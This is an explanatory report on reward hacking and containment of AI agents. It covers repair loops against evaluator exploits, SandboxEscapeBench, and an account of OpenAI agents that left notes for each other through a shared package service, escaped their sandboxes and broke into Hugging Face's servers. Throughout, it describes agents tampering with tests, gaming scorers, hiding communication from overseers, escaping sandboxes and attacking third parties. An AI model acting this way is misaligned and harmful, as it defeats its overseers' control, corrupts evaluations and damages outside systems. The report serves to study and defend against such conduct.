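Where the tests run also matters, because a more thorough test gives little protection if the agent has altered the program that runs it. Terminal Bench ran its tests in the environment where the agent had just worked, by default with the same permissions as the agent. All eight known exploits tampered with software that the tests depend on. The most effective succeeded in 87.3% of attempts before the repairs and 72.9% after.

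People had found those eight exploits, and agents had not used them outside experiments. The fall from 39% to 17% for the model's own exploits is therefore a better guide to ordinary use than the fall from 50% to 39%.

Some evaluators can't be fixed without changing the environment. In one Terminal Bench task, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Ordinary deletion leaves the same visible result, so no test that runs inside that environment can detect whether the agent overwrote the file first.

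The Terminal Bench repairs also reduced the share of honest attempts that passed, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a check that compared the agent's calculations with a reference. The check stopped agents from falsely reporting success, but it also rejected solutions that used a legitimate, slightly different formula.

A repair can even make a task easier to exploit. When the hacker could not read the evaluator, the known exploits succeeded more often on the repaired Terminal Bench tasks (50.7%) than on the originals (42.9%), not counting honest solutions. Zhong and colleagues think this hacker never tried exploits of that kind, so the fixer did not block them and added new code that they could use.

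### Grading in a separate environment

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), an October follow-up, addresses the shared environment. The software first runs a reference solution and lists the files it changes. When an agent later finishes the task, the software copies only the listed files to a fresh sandbox, where the evaluator runs. The agent can't reach that sandbox, so the method restricts the agent as well as changing the evaluator.

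Separation stops an agent from tampering directly with the tests or the tools they use. The agent can still pass a weak check by submitting, for example, an invented report with the right headings. The list of copied files can also be too broad. In one task it covered the agent's whole working folder, which let the agent's own versions of the tests replace the real ones. If the evaluator has to run the submitted program, that program can still interfere from inside the sandbox.

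After separating the evaluator, the researchers ran a new hacker-fixer loop for up to 15 rounds, in which the fixer could also shorten the list. For Terminal Bench the loop used GPT-5.6-Luna, and the test used stronger models on 102 tasks, with three attempts at each. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

| Share of attempts that succeeded | Original | Separated | Separated and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
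| Exploits, without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Exploits, given the eight known ones | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Exploits, able to read the evaluator | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest work | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation alone stopped most of the known exploits, while the June repairs had stopped very few. It hardly affected a model that could read the evaluator's code. That model still had another exploit available on almost every task after direct tampering was blocked. We can't tell in how many runs the block made it switch exploits, because it may have been using output-based exploits in some of them all along. When the same model couldn't read the evaluator's code, it succeeded less than half as often as before, so in most of those runs it did not find the exploits that remained.

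The pattern was similar on KernelBench and SETA, a large set of automatically generated terminal tasks. On KernelBench, Opus 5's unaided success rate fell from 93.1% to 3.1% with separation and to zero with repairs, but it still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts when it could read the repaired evaluator. On SETA after repairs, it succeeded in 35.1% of attempts unaided and 74.2% when it could read the repaired evaluator.

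The follow-up also checked repairs more carefully. A model reviewed each one, the software replayed earlier honest solutions, and a new solver attempted the task. In an image-classification task, one repair passed all 11 replays, but its file list left out a file that the new solver's program needed. The loop rejected the repair, and the fixer added the missing file. With all three checks removed, honest success fell to 71.2%.

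### Whether more rounds keep helping

On Terminal Bench, the success rate of Opus 5 with access to the evaluator fell from 96.1% after separation to 76.8% after two rounds, 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. The first two rounds lowered it by an average of almost 10 percentage points each, and the last five by less than 1 point each. The model's unaided success rate was 13.1% after round five and barely changed after that. The success rate with access was still falling in the last rounds, but nothing suggests that it would have reached zero.

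*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* reported a similar result from a longer experiment, which extended training in five of its simulated institutions from 10 rounds of patching to 100. The models' scores levelled off early, but the models kept finding new loopholes unless a patch repaired the reward itself.

Repeated rounds of repair worked better than one large repair. Zeng and colleagues tested the single repair by collecting up to 15 successful exploits for each task and fixing them all at once, subject to the same checks on honest work. With access to the evaluator, Opus 5 still succeeded in 83.3% of its exploit attempts, compared with 63.1% after the full loop of repairs. The full loop cost about six times as much ($153 against $25 in model fees), so some of the difference may come from the extra searching.

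Some exploits, though, only come to light once an earlier one has stopped working. One KernelBench task asks for a fast program that averages a large array of numbers. The evaluator was already separate, and the hacker found five exploits in succession:

| Round | Kind of exploit | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tampering with stored answers | Copy only the solution file to the sandbox |
| 2 | Leakage of stored answers | Run the agent's program before producing the answers |
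| 3 | Tampering with the reference program | Run the agent's program without permission to change it |
| 4 | Correct work only during the correctness check | Check the output of every timed run |
| 5 | Reuse of an earlier answer during timing | Use a new input for every run |

The first three repairs blocked access to files, and the hacker moved on to exploits that needed only its own program's output. All five repairs passed the checks on honest work. The hacker then failed three times, and the loop marked the task "robust". When Opus 5 tried the finished version, it found a sixth exploit, which distorted the speed measurement.

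Repairs worked better on other tasks. One SETA task is to write a program that shuts down other programs in an orderly way. Before the repairs, all three of Opus 5's attempts to exploit the task succeeded. After four repairs, all three failed, even when it had the evaluator's code, and all three of its honest attempts succeeded.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic result for whole benchmarks. Their auditing agent, BenchJack, found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. On four benchmarks that the researchers considered free of fatal design flaws, repeated repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. Two of these, WebArena and OSWorld, had no exploitable tasks left after three rounds, though this finding depends on BenchJack's ability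 to find exploits. The other six benchmarks had basic design faults that patches could not be expected to fix.

### Repairs before and during training

Developers who train agents have a stronger reason to close exploits, because training reinforces whatever earns reward. Two reports from late 2026 describe how developers went about closing them.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) deals mainly with leaked solutions. Many of its coding tasks ask an agent to fix a bug that already has a public fix. In early experiments the model looked up that fix instead of working one out. Xiaomi removed later versions from each project's history, deleted build files and caches that could contain the answer, and cut off network access to the published code.

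Xiaomi then told a "hack agent" to look for remaining exploits, starting from the known ones. The agent found many that had not appeared in training and that the clean-up had missed. Xiaomi fixed these and kept rerunning the agent, fixing the further weaknesses it found, until it could no longer exploit any of the environments.

Even then, Xiaomi kept auditing runs during training and used the findings for further clean-up. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of runs throughout. This low rate can't be attributed to the closed leaks alone, because Xiaomi had also trained the model on examples of correcting its own cheating, told it not to look up solutions, and given zero reward to runs caught using a leaked answer.

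The 2% also includes only cheating that the graders confirmed. In separate training runs scored by tests alone, agents increasingly loosened validation, hid errors and changed settings to suit the evaluation, none of which requires a leaked answer. Agents trained with a grader that also compared the quality of passing solutions tended to write smaller changes that stayed within the request.

In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much leaks can distort training. In an early run on a group of programming tasks called CodeWorld, agents copied leaked code in 12.33% of all attempts and in 42.84% of the rewarded attempts that training reinforced. The team removed the leaked code from project histories, build folders and installed copies, and restored the test files before scoring.

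Their office tasks needed a different kind of repair. A language model graded these tasks and was too lenient about malformed tool calls, giving one run full marks even though the software had rejected 90 of its calls. Soon almost every call was malformed and the reward collapsed. This was a grading fault more than an exploit, since the agents ended up scoring nothing, but the repairs followed a familiar course:

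- The team went back to step 70 and deducted points for each malformed call. Training deteriorated again at step 146.
- It went back to step 130 and shortened the runs. Training collapsed at step 187.
- It went back to step 170 and ended a run with zero reward at the first malformed call. Training then stayed stable until step 270.

The first two repairs failed after 76 and 57 steps. The third lasted for at least 100 steps, but that is not long enough to call the problem solved.

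### What a failed search can show

Whether a search finds exploits depends heavily on who is searching. Zhong and colleagues also ran their KernelBench loop with a hacker that could not read the evaluator and fixers that did not share repairs. This hacker found no more exploits after two rounds. After the repairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro could still carry out 52% of the known exploits, and Claude Opus 4.7's own exploits succeeded 61% of the time, the same rate as before.

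Their full loop had the opposite problem. Neither test model had succeeded since round eight, but the hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds, so the test models' zero success rate did not mean the exploits had run out.

The number of attempts matters as much. If an exploit works in one attempt out of five, a hacker that tries it three times has about a 51% chance (0.8³) of failing every time. Across the three benchmarks in the October study, Opus 5 could at first exploit 295 tasks without help. After the repairs, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them. Three failures on a task are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, the upper end of a 95% interval. The results for all 201 tasks are good evidence that exploiting them became harder, but they don't show that any particular task is secure.

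Zhong and colleagues argue that a hacker from the same generation of models as the agent it guards against will probably think of the same exploits. This is a reason to repeat the search whenever a new model arrives, and it makes a failed search better evidence that a similar model won't find an exploit during a short evaluation. The argument is less helpful for training, which involves far more attempts. Each step of Xiaomi's training used about 25,000 runs. If an exploit that works across many tasks turns up in one run in a thousand, three attempts would miss it 99.7% of the time, but about 25 runs in a single training step would use it, and the reward would make it more common in the next step.

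## Sandboxes and the routes out of them

Zeng and colleagues stopped most of the known exploits on Terminal Bench by running the evaluator in a sandbox that agents could not reach. This fix works only as long as the sandbox stays secure. When a company tests how well a model can attack computers, the sandbox protects other people's systems as well as the score.

### What each barrier separates

Most sandboxes for agents start with a container, a group of programs with its own view of the computer's files, running programs and network connections. These programs still share the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else that runs there. The kernel keeps the container separate, so a flaw in the kernel may let an agent out.

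A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor runs it on the real computer. An agent that takes over that kernel still controls only the simulated computer, unless it also finds a flaw in the hypervisor or can use something the two computers share, such as a folder.

Neither barrier limits which other computers the agent may contact. A network allowlist does, by allowing connections only to listed destinations. It does not control what a listed service does next, and some services can contact the internet themselves.

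| Barrier | What it separates | What its operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Programs on the same computer | The shared kernel, the software that starts containers, and the container's settings |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system from its host | The hypervisor and anything the machine shares with the host |
| Network allowlist | The sandbox from unlisted destinations | The software that applies the list, and every service on it |

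Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that large providers of AI models usually add a virtual machine or a similar layer, while many open-source agents run in plain containers. They cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a shared kernel is generally not a strong enough boundary on its own. The Centre recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove access the program doesn't need. A container specialist writes more bluntly that "Containers don't contain" in iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*.

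### Three ways a sandbox can fail

A sandbox's software may have a flaw, which the operator can patch only after someone has found it.

A sandbox can also fail because its settings are wrong, even if its software is sound. Somebody might start a container with access to the host's files for convenience and forget to remove that access. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 model found a misconfigured control service on the computer running its hacking exercise and, as Marchand and colleagues recount, used it to read protected files.

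A sandbox can fail even when every part works as configured, because a permitted service has more authority than the operator intended. For example, an operator may cut agents off from the internet and let them contact only a service that supplies packages, the ready-made software that most programs need. If the agents can also store things there, they can leave messages for one another. Lampson's rule for confined programs would allow such a service only if the operator trusted it fully or confined it too.

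In all three cases, the agent commits a breach if it does what the sandbox was meant to prevent, as the robot arm did when it forced its disabled gripper open. Fixing a flaw with a software update or correcting a wrong setting doesn't usually interfere with legitimate work, but narrowing a permitted service often does, because the operator allowed the service to support that work.

### A benchmark with planted weaknesses

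Marchand and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models can break out of containers. Each of its 18 tasks places an agent in a container with a deliberate weakness, either a bad setting or a documented software flaw. The agent can run commands and is told to escape, but it isn't told what the weakness is. It succeeds if it reads a secret text stored outside the container. The researchers run the container inside a virtual machine, so an agent that gets out is still in another sandbox.

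Six tasks have a weakness in the kernel, eight in the software that runs containers or in that software's settings, and four in the system that manages groups of containers. Three experts rated the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 5.

In the first tests, each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their attempts. They did well at the two easiest levels, which a specialist would solve in under half an hour. They succeeded 40% of the time at level 3 and never at levels 4 and 5. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

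The scores measure persistence as well as skill. GPT-5.2, a later model than GPT-5, escaped in only 27% of attempts. In 92% of its failures it stopped trying before its tokens ran out, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 never stopped early.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped from all 18 containers at least once in five attempts, so the benchmark, then less than two months old, can no longer show whether a newer model is better at this. But the comparison with the earlier models overstates Mythos Preview's advantage in two ways. It could use 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as they could. And "at least once in five attempts" is an easier standard than an average, since a model with a 50% chance of escaping on each attempt would meet it on 97% of tasks (1 − 0.5⁵). Even so, Mythos Preview solved tasks at the levels where the earlier models had never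 succeeded.

The agent failed in 14 of 90 attempts (five at each of 18 tasks), a success rate of about 84%. In all 14 failures the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the agent's actions had crashed it. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it would end a real escape and alert the operator.

### Why this is not a test of a well-kept sandbox

Every container in the benchmark has a way out, and the researchers checked that it works. The results therefore show how often a model finds and uses a known weakness that is present. Let *s* be that success rate, and let *w* be the share of real sandboxes that have such a weakness. The chance of an escape by this route is then

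*w* × *s*.

SandboxEscapeBench measures *s* but does not estimate *w*. If one sandbox in ten had a weakness of this kind, a model with *s* = 0.84 would escape from about 8% of all sandboxes. If operators kept every sandbox updated and correctly configured, the model would escape from none by these routes, though it might still find an undocumented flaw.

The tests differ from ordinary use in other ways too. The researchers asked the agent to escape, gave it full control inside the container in most tasks, and had nobody monitoring it. They didn't test escapes through the hypervisor. Their agents were fairly simple, and Marchand and colleagues expect that better-equipped ones could do better.

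The benchmark's development provides one small piece of evidence about *w*. Models escaped in four ways that nobody had planned, two of which relied on default login details that the researchers had left in the virtual machine. The team then closed all four routes. Computer security specialists had left these openings in sandboxes they built specifically to test escapes, so developers who set up a container in a hurry will probably leave more.

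### What OpenAI allowed its agents to do

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report traces the break-in to a package service.

OpenAI ran its agents in containers and cut many of them off from the internet. Some tasks still needed software packages, so it hosted a package service inside its research network. Agents could contact the service, which could fetch packages from outside. OpenAI gave many of the agents the same login details for the service. In most runs, OpenAI intended the agents to work separately.

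The trouble began in training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from documents that it could not open without internet access. It failed to reach them through the package service, but stored a file there in the attempt. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a file about proteins, asked for it in a note it left in the service. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own, and the notes grew into a message board.

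Agents posted to the message board by writing to the service with the login details they had received for installing packages. OpenAI confirms that they did so "without exploiting a vulnerability". Because each agent had permission to use the service, they could communicate with one another through it.

Agents did need a flaw to reach the internet. By 26 May, they had exploited one in the package service to send requests through it, relying partly on information from the message board. A team at OpenAI noticed both activities around that time.

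### What OpenAI closed, and what came back

A month later the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must attack flawed software and retrieve a secret text, called a flag, to prove the attack worked. On 26 June they used another flaw to gain administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call traced the alert to the test but decided to let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this alert and the May observation among the warnings OpenAI had received.

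On 4 July the agents' heavy use brought the service down. Responders then found signs of the takeover, and OpenAI rebuilt the service. The table shows the agents' two uses of the service from May to July.

| Date | Messages between agents | Internet access |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents leave notes, using the login details they were given | Agents use a flaw in the service |
| 5–6 July | The rebuild clears the notes, and new runs no longer receive the shared login details | OpenAI blocks vulnerable functions and limits the requests agents can make |
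| 8 July | Agents leave notes in a different form | Agents get out through the service again |
| 20 July | OpenAI disables 311 storage areas used for messages | OpenAI blocks all outgoing connections, and later removes the service |

The rebuilt service went online early on 6 July. Three attempts to reach the internet through it failed that day. The first successful attempt came about 47 hours after the rebuild, and the first new message came about 63 hours after the rebuild. OpenAI attributes the agents' escape to a separate, previously unknown flaw.

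OpenAI aimed its repairs mainly at the flaw that had given agents administrator control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the people in charge of the response did not yet understand the significance of the message board, and that the rebuild wiped it only as a side effect. The return of the messages shows how little protection an accidental repair gives. The internet access is better evidence that agents can replace a blocked route, because OpenAI had restricted the kinds of request they could make and their first attempts had failed.

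The rebuild also did not change the agents' training. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. It had trained during the weeks when other agents were using the message board and the internet, and OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more frequent over one of its training runs. The agents using the clean service had therefore already learned to look for such uses of it.

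Other barriers worked until an agent found a way around them. On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine containing its test sandbox. It tried to contact the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then got out through the package service, which those controls allowed it to reach.

### What the agents did outside

Between 10 and 13 July the agents extended their access by using flaws in Hugging Face's systems and login details that its customers had accidentally made public. They ran their own programs on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about activity inside its own network.

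Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined the attack, but many of those probably never found the board. Some agents that did find it refused to help, and wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical.

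These numbers are approximate because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They confirm that the new message board needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, and that the software was not designed to stop its users from communicating.

OpenAI describes the agents' goal as finding the solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think it was mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag, and they aimed to get past that check. Many of them were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

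OpenAI's version of the scorer did not perform the check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full credit. Instead, they broke into another company's systems for information that could not have raised their scores. A designer who looked only for actions that would raise the score would have missed this risk, because the agents acted on what they believed about the scorer.

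Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The events give some support to that view, since the controls failed at a service OpenAI had approved. They are weaker evidence about what better controls could have done, because OpenAI left the service running for weeks after a team had seen agents misuse it.

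### Escapes by mistake and escapes on request

Anthropic has disclosed simpler cases, in which an environment thought to be offline was connected to the internet. An agent in such an environment has no barrier to defeat. It may use the connection without any sign that this is forbidden, because an open connection looks the same whether or not the operator meant to leave it open. The fault lies in the set-up, and an operator can often find it before a test by trying to contact an outside address from inside the sandbox. This check would not have revealed OpenAI's problem, because direct connections from its sandboxes failed, as OpenAI intended, and the way out was through a permitted service.

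Mythos Preview's escapes in SandboxEscapeBench differ in another way, because the researchers had told the model to escape. The results therefore measure its ability to escape, but not how often it would do so unasked. OpenAI's agents had no instructions to escape, but they did have instructions to attack software, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public models have, to measure the agents' full ability. Crossing from a permitted target to a forbidden one is a smaller step for such an agent than for one that is filling in a spreadsheet. Still, the attempt on 8 May came from an agent whose task was to fill in a spreadsheet, so hacking tasks can't be the whole explanation.

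### A second escape in September

On 26 August, OpenAI described its planned repairs, which included fewer outgoing connections and stricter limits on shared services. On 20 September, another research model reached beyond its sandbox.

*What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) describes a model in training that had to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. Its search tool returned irrelevant results, so it tried to contact the large search engines directly, but the sandbox blocked the connections. It then looked for other services it could reach, found one still open, and used it to question a public chatbot. After a test question worked, it sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues about the author, and in the other four the model asked how to search the web, open websites or find another way out.

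In July, many agents took part over several days, so it is hard to tell which of them switched routes. Here a single agent was blocked and switched to an open route in the same run. It used an ordinary network service, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* attributes the opening to a configuration error. OpenAI could therefore close it by correcting a setting, without removing anything the task needed.

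The agent ran for two and a half hours, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) adds that the mechanism for stopping it failed. OpenAI then paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

### OpenAI's controls since then

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before they continue any training by reward of their most advanced models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November and describes the controls then in place. As EconoTimes summarises them, they include the following:

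- OpenAI trains models without live internet access, inside sandboxes and network barriers.
- Teams of its own models try to escape from the sandboxes or reach the internet.
- Monitors follow everything that its most advanced research models do. If one reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.
- A central system called Control Room can halt a model's output.

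Offline training deals most directly with what went wrong in July. Agents may be able to reach the internet through a package service that has its own connection, but not through an offline one that holds only stored copies of packages. They could still use a shared service to communicate with each other, so OpenAI also has to keep their tasks apart.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company's own models tested these barriers, they escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. This testing lets OpenAI repair weaknesses before a model in training finds them, but it can miss some, as the hacker-fixer loops can.

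OpenAI uses several barriers so that no single failure lets an agent out. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1 agent in 100 gets out of its virtual machine, and 1 in 100 of those gets past the network barrier. If the barriers fail independently, 1 agent in 10,000 escapes. In a test with 20,000 agents, the chance of at least one escape is still about 86%. If 1 agent in 200 also finds a permitted service that leads around both barriers, about 100 agents escape, however strong the barriers are. Extra barriers therefore help most when they do not all depend on the same service.

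Much of the evidence for the monitors comes from past runs. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had studied that incident to help the monitors recognise this kind of behaviour, so they ought to do well on it. The September escape is a fairer test because it was new. Monitors detected it, but OpenAI still needed hours to stop the agent.

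OpenAI also measured how often models attack its infrastructure during ExploitGym when they run with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. In some tests, this setup reduced the models' tendency to attack by a factor of more than 100, which is a large effect for a measure that consists partly of instructions. As a rough guide, a hundredfold reduction would have cut 700 attackers to 7. That could still have been enough to start the main message board, which a single agent did in July.

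None of this gives a rate of escapes before and after the new controls. EconoTimes also reports that, on the day OpenAI published its description, California's attorney general announced a lawsuit over at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped from test environments. Turning that total into a rate would require knowing how many runs there were and how many of the incidents came after each change.

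The speed of OpenAI's response is important because OpenAI did not claim that its sandboxes were impossible to breach. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if Control Room itself goes down. The 35 seconds start only once a person or a monitor has decided to stop the work, so they can't be compared directly with the two and a half hours in September. In June the staff on call had an alert and a correct explanation of its cause, but let the test continue.

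## Why agents look for another route, and when they stop

Barriers and monitors don't remove an agent's reason to look for a way around a restriction, because a restriction changes what the agent can do but not what earns it a reward. Whether a blocked agent works honestly, reports failure or tries another exploit depends on how hard the honest work is, whether it can report a problem, what its instructions say and how its developers trained it.

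### When honest work gets harder

Thaman wrote a standard and a hard version of each step in the Reward Hacking Benchmark. The hard versions had more data, less time and memory, and more hidden checks, but the same exploits were available. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. The table shows the exploit rates for six of the 13 models.

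| Model | Standard | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The exploit rate rose on harder tasks for all 13 models. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to rule out chance, but if difficulty had no effect and each rate were equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would rise in only about one experiment in 8,000. A developer who sees no exploits on easy tasks therefore can't assume there will be none on harder ones.

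Thaman concludes that agents turn to an exploit when it is simpler than the honest solution. The agents' written reasoning often fits this. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploit runs included an explicit justification, and in the published examples the agents describe the exploit as a practical way to save work. One agent reasoned that checking a folder next to the logs would be much more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes. Written reasoning can leave out what drove a choice, so it is weaker evidence than the change in rates.

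Suppose an agent takes the route with the highest value, defined as the chance of passing the evaluator minus penalties for effort and for any reluctance the agent learned in training.

| Route | Value on the standard task | Value on the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Exploit A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Exploit B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reporting failure | 0 | 0 |

On the standard task, the agent works honestly whether or not the designer blocks exploit A. On the hard task, it uses exploit A, and if the designer blocks A, it switches to exploit B. It works honestly only after the designer blocks both. If the task is impossible, honest work is worth no more than reporting failure, so the agent tries every exploit with a positive value before it gives up. Real agents don't calculate such values, but the example shows how a restriction that is unnecessary on easy tasks can merely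 replace one exploit with another on hard ones.

Agents' use of exploits seems to depend on how hard the honest work is compared with the exploit. This could help explain why ImpossibleBench seems to contradict Thaman's result. In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues found that models exploited altered tasks more often when the original versions were easier. Honest work can't pass an altered task at any difficulty, so making the task harder doesn't make an exploit more attractive. A harder task also makes the exploit harder, since the agent still has to understand the project. And the benchmark counts only successful exploits, so failed attempts on hard tasks don't appear in the rate.

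Agents may also be more inclined to cheat when they can't check their own work. In Thaman's chained tasks, the exploit rate rose sharply at a length of five and then levelled off. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. If longer chains just gave agents more chances to cheat, the rate should have kept climbing. However, Thaman ran only 65 chains of each length across all the models, so the average rate of 8.1% at length five amounts to about five chains, which is too few to show which explanation is right.

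### Tasks that no model had solved

In the OpenAI incident, agents often had no prospect of succeeding through honest work. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22%) had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Even more of the tasks may have been impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that agents can't complete about 30% to 40% of the tasks by the intended method. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above 198. Either the estimate is too high, or models got some of their accepted answers in an unintended way, which OpenAI's scorer did not check for.

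OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. To measure the agents' full ability, it had given some of them far larger budgets than its public products allow. But an agent that runs longer also has more time to find the board, so the trend doesn't prove that longer reasoning makes an agent more willing to cheat.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested reasoning effort directly and found a weak effect. All six models they compared used exploits more often at high effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploits. The two Claude models did no better without reasoning than with it.

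A company could leave out tasks that no model has solved, but some of these would show whether a new model can do more than its predecessors. It could instead keep them and give agents an acceptable way to say that a task can't be done.

### A way to report failure

Agents in the main ImpossibleBench experiment had instructions to stop if a test contradicted the specification, but the software still required them to complete a fixed number of turns. Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task end the run at once by submitting a phrase asking for human intervention.

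On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the exit cut GPT-5's exploit rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original tasks fell only slightly.

An exit is the opposite of a restriction because it adds a permitted action. With the exit available, most of GPT-5's exploits disappeared, even though every exploit it had used was still possible. Taking the exit earned no points on the tests, so GPT-5 didn't choose it for a higher score. A likely explanation is that GPT-5 had been exploiting tests partly because it had no other accepted way to finish.

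Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a similar difference between developers. In their three settings with impossible tasks, they told models how to leave the task or skip the part they couldn't do. Exploits fell sharply for models from OpenAI and xAI, but stayed about the same or rose slightly for the others. The option worked better in the data-entry setting than in the programming settings. In data entry, the exploit rate dropped below 3% for every model except Grok 4, for which it fell to 7%.

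Neither study explains why Claude models respond less. They may more often fail to recognise that a task is faulty. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 defended an altered test about an outdated setting name on compatibility grounds. An agent that believes it can satisfy both the request and the tests has no reason to ask for help.

Developers could also reward agents for reporting impossible tasks. In the invented example, a value of 0.65 for reporting failure would make it worth more than either exploit on the hard task, but also more than honest work, which is worth 0.45. The agent would then give up on a task it might have completed. To avoid this, developers need to check that a task is impossible before they reward the report.

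In about 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI incident, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people to what other agents were doing. None of them did so. Some saw no way to do it, and others thought it was not their task. A clear reporting channel might have helped the first group, but those agents did not look for one.

Asking agents afterwards whether they cheated is unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably report it when asked.

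### Prompts and feedback

Zhong and colleagues also compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, all of which prohibited changes to the tests. The loosest told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The next left out the request to pass the tests. With either of these, GPT-5 and o3 exploited more than 85% of the tasks. The strictest prompt told the agent that if it found a faulty test, it should stop and explain the fault, and not shape the program to fit the test. GPT-5's exploit rate then fell from as much as 92% to 1%, and o3's was 33%.

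The choice of prompt made no significant difference to performance on the original problems. But the strict prompt was much less effective at reducing exploits in larger projects. GPT-5 exploited 66% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks with a looser prompt and 54% with a strict one, while Claude Opus 4.1 exploited 55% with the looser prompt and 50% with the strict one. A developer who tested the strict prompt only on short problems would greatly overestimate its effect in larger projects.

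Feedback had a smaller influence. When agents could submit more than once and learn which tests had failed, the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and the exploit rate on the conflicting tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. Feedback also helps an agent correct an exploit that didn't work the first time, and the experiment doesn't show which effect raised the exploit rate.

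A refusal from a permission system also gives the agent feedback, which is another reason to limit how often a blocked agent may try again, as Claude Code does.

### What training reinforces

Wiblin, a podcast host, argues that developers train models to convince them a problem is solved, which is different from training models to solve it. If so, an agent may start a new task already inclined to look for exploits.

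Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples, had an exploit rate of 0.6% (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the initial training to reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The intervals are far apart, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, which was similar in all four task families.

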